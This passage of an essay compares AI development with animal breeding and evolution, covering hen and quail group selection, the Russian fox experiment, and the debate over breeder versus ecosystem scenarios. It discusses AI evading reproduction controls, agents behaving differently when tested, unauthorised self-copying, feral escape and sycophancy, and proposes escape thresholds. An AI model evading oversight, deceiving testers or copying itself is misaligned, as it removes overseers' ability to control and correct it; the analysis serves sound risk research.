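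Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich apply it to a self-aware AI that wants to continue existing whatever its designers want. A docile AI that replaces a worker is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by theirs. They could therefore be right that human selection will not produce a drive to dominate, while Hendrycks is right that the AI systems people choose will spread at other people's expense.

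Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argue in *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026) that evolution could also be dangerous for reasons other than selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues note, for example, that the terse, inaccurate agents in the market for arithmetic resembled the selfish ones Hendrycks describes, although none was pursuing its own interests. A hospital that relied on such agents would be in danger even if they had no desires.

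### Hens and the unit of selection

Controlling which animals reproduce doesn't guarantee that breeders get what they want. An egg farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs can end up with fewer eggs in total because, according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, and they peck and cannibalise the others.

Animal breeders deal with this by counting a hen's effect on her cage mates. In a cage of n hens,

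**total effect = effect on own output + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate's output**

Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 20 extra eggs but makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer. The cage's total output changes by 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 eggs. A breeder who compares individual hens will choose her, because she lays 25 more eggs than each of her cage mates. If every hen inherits her behaviour, each gains 20 eggs by attacking and loses 40 by being attacked, for a net loss of 20.

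William Muir avoided this by selecting whole cages. He housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine, then kept or rejected each family based on the group's performance, as *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, which was similar to that of unselected hens living alone, with no cage mates to attack them.

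Muir selected his hens by group, but they were also related, so his experiment cannot separate the effects of group selection and relatedness. Either one was enough to make signals useful among the Lausanne robots. Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles suggest that relatedness is not essential in animals either. Wade formed groups at random and selected them for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups changed population size in both directions, but selecting individuals did not.

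A breeder can also keep selecting individuals but give them credit or blame for their effects on others. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines of Japanese quail that had limited access to food. Researchers bred both for weight, and in one line they also counted each bird's estimated effect on its companions. That line gained roughly 12 grams over 23 rounds of selection. The other line, selected only for birds' effects on their own weight, gained nothing, and its mortality rose. Its birds had become worse companions, which cancelled the improvement in their own ability to grow.

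Selection between groups seems to be rare in nature. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* explains that it works best when groups are small, members are closely related, few individuals move between groups, and no member of a failed group breeds. A farmer can create all of these conditions, and so could a developer who selects teams of AI agents. The developer would have to reject a failing team's best performer along with the rest, since that agent may have done well by harming its teammates.

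The choice of group also determines whose losses count. Muir's method protected the other hens in the cage because their deaths and lost eggs lowered the cage's score. If a developer selects teams of sales agents by their joint revenue, the score leaves out the losses of customers the agents mislead.

### Foxes and side effects

The Russian fox experiment shows that people can breed for docility itself. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness, and Lyudmila Trut later took over the work. They tested how each fox reacted to people and bred from only a small fraction. Trut reported in *American Scientist* in 1999 that 18% of pups in the tenth generation were "elite", meaning that they whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, and that 35% were by the twentieth.

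The foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. Some had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, which are common in other domestic animals. Belyaev and Trut thought selection for tameness had altered hormones and early development, which then affected the rest of the body. If so, the new features were correlated traits.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 19th century and already favoured unusual coats and calmer animals. Photographs showed tame foxes with white patches decades before Belyaev began. Trut and colleagues replied that those foxes were very different from the ones their experiment produced.

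Trut's figures show the changes were uneven. Tightly curled tails were about 11 times as common in the tame foxes as in other farm foxes, but floppy ears were only about a third more common. Because few foxes bred in each generation, drift could have made some inherited features common by chance. The evidence that selection increased tameness is much stronger, especially since the same institute bred another line for aggression, and those foxes became hostile to people. Tameness may have affected other traits too, but showing this would require several separate lines, each compared with a line bred at random from the same founders.

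Developers who select AI for docility would need similar comparisons to find the side effects of that selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that people select AI to be useful, and so expects it to become submissive rather than dominant. But it warns mainly that an AI bred to please people will confirm their unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. This problem comes from the breeder's own preference, because users may like being agreed with.

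### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not. They warn that self-copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra.

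The researchers also doubt that breeding AI will resemble breeding cattle. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have mostly selected traits that don't help an animal escape, such as milk or coat colour, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Intelligence isn't necessary for this, though, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates mammals. Imperfect control of reproduction will also select for AI systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want people to keep complete, central control over AI reproduction.

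Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, condensed from an essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI is still domesticated. The PNAS paper had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that determined which of its agents had offspring. Chess computers have also become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

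The chess example is weak evidence, because a chess program can act only by choosing moves. Developers select modern agents for planning, writing code and overcoming obstacles on real computers, and the same skills would help an agent copy itself. Boudry is right that these skills don't give an agent a motive to copy itself, but Tierra's parasites didn't need a motive to copy themselves.

Müller and colleagues had also argued that nobody is really in charge when anyone can download a model and alter it. Developers may select for docility, while platforms that use their models select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry compares this to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. They produced many different breeds because they wanted different things. A variety of selectors should similarly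 reduce the chance that all AI becomes power-hungry.

That argument holds only where the selectors disagree. Nearly all of them may want AI that is cheap, quick and persuasive, and any trait correlated with those qualities could then spread everywhere. Boudry argues that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that appear to deceive. That is true of deception companies detect, but the same retraining could favour deception they miss.

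*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even human breeders may fail, because they will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails this way once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, yet a million tasks in use would produce about 100 failures. The developer would need to test about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

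Breeding that repeats a test every generation can remove more faulty variants than a single test. If developers gave every variant 1,000 new tasks in each generation and discarded any that failed, they would remove about 10% of the faulty variants each time. The fault would then become rarer even if faulty variants were copied 5% more than the others. But this assumes that the fault appears as often in tests as in use, which would not hold for an agent that behaves differently when tested.

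Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always judged by outward traits. People bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genes. This is true, but breeding this way has had mixed results. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A faulty AI model can harm far more people than a bad batch of potatoes, because developers can copy it to millions of users before anyone notices the fault.

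Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could allow it to begin, and they think the stakes justify acting before the timing is certain. Boudry objects that caution can do harm too, and blames excessive fear of nuclear power for deaths from air pollution. But Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree more about how near the danger is than about what to do.

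They also disagree about how bad an escape would be. Boudry expects that some AI will eventually "go feral" and reproduce without supervision, but thinks defenders would keep it in check, as they have with computer viruses for decades. However, *The Selfish Machine?* notes that most computer viruses have no source of heritable variation. People usually have to write the next version. Feral AI that could rewrite itself would be harder to contain, although defenders would have AI as well.

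### When AI designs its successors

Neither comparison fits an AI system that designs the next one. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that genetic mutations are random, whereas such a system would direct its descendants' design. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that an AI planning its own evolution would not be subject to blind selection, so there is no Darwinian reason to expect it to become selfish. But dogs became docile because their breeders wanted them to be, and if the AI is the breeder, the outcome depends on the AI's own goals.

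The change could also happen quickly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three processes. In Darwinian evolution, a better-adapted lineage spreads only by leaving more copies, which is slow when the lineage starts rare. In Lamarckian evolution, agents also pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. In agent-directed evolution, they generate and select new variants as well. If agents learn well enough, each process is faster than the one before, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake in how they evaluate the agents.

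People might also gradually stop acting as breeders. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems that benefit people have an advantage while they depend on people to restore them. A growing AI population can weaken this advantage by spreading limited human help over more systems. The advantage also depends on people directing their help towards the systems that benefit them. This takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, each person does better by leaving that effort to others. People who do this are the human counterparts of the second-order free-riders in the donor game. In the model, restrictions on deployment can also change how AI evolves, but once people remove them, selection again favours whatever reproduces best.

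### Thresholds for evolvable AI

If control can erode gradually, regulators need some way to tell when a system is leaving the breeder's hands. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and can be inherited.
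- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting itself or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, sales or success in evading removal.
- It can act on its environment through web browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

The simulated market for arithmetic had the first four, but its agents could only submit answers, so they could not spread outside the experiment. An assessment of the language model alone would not have detected the evolution, because only the prompts changed.

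Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models, to help investigators find every relative of a faulty agent. Before release, developers would have to ensure agents cannot acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. They would have to give each variant a revocable signature and test whether agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

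Most of these are pass-or-fail rules rather than measured thresholds. A useful measure would be the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes. At 0.8, a single escaped copy leads on average to about five copies, including itself, before the lineage dies out, while at 1.2 the number of copies grows about sixfold in ten generations.

A safe limit on the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes, would have to be well below 1, because every copy is another chance for a variant that spreads better to arise. At 0.98, one escape leads to about 50 copies on average, ten times as many as at 0.8. Developers could estimate the reproduction number in a sealed test network, but the estimate would apply only to the variants and defences they tested.
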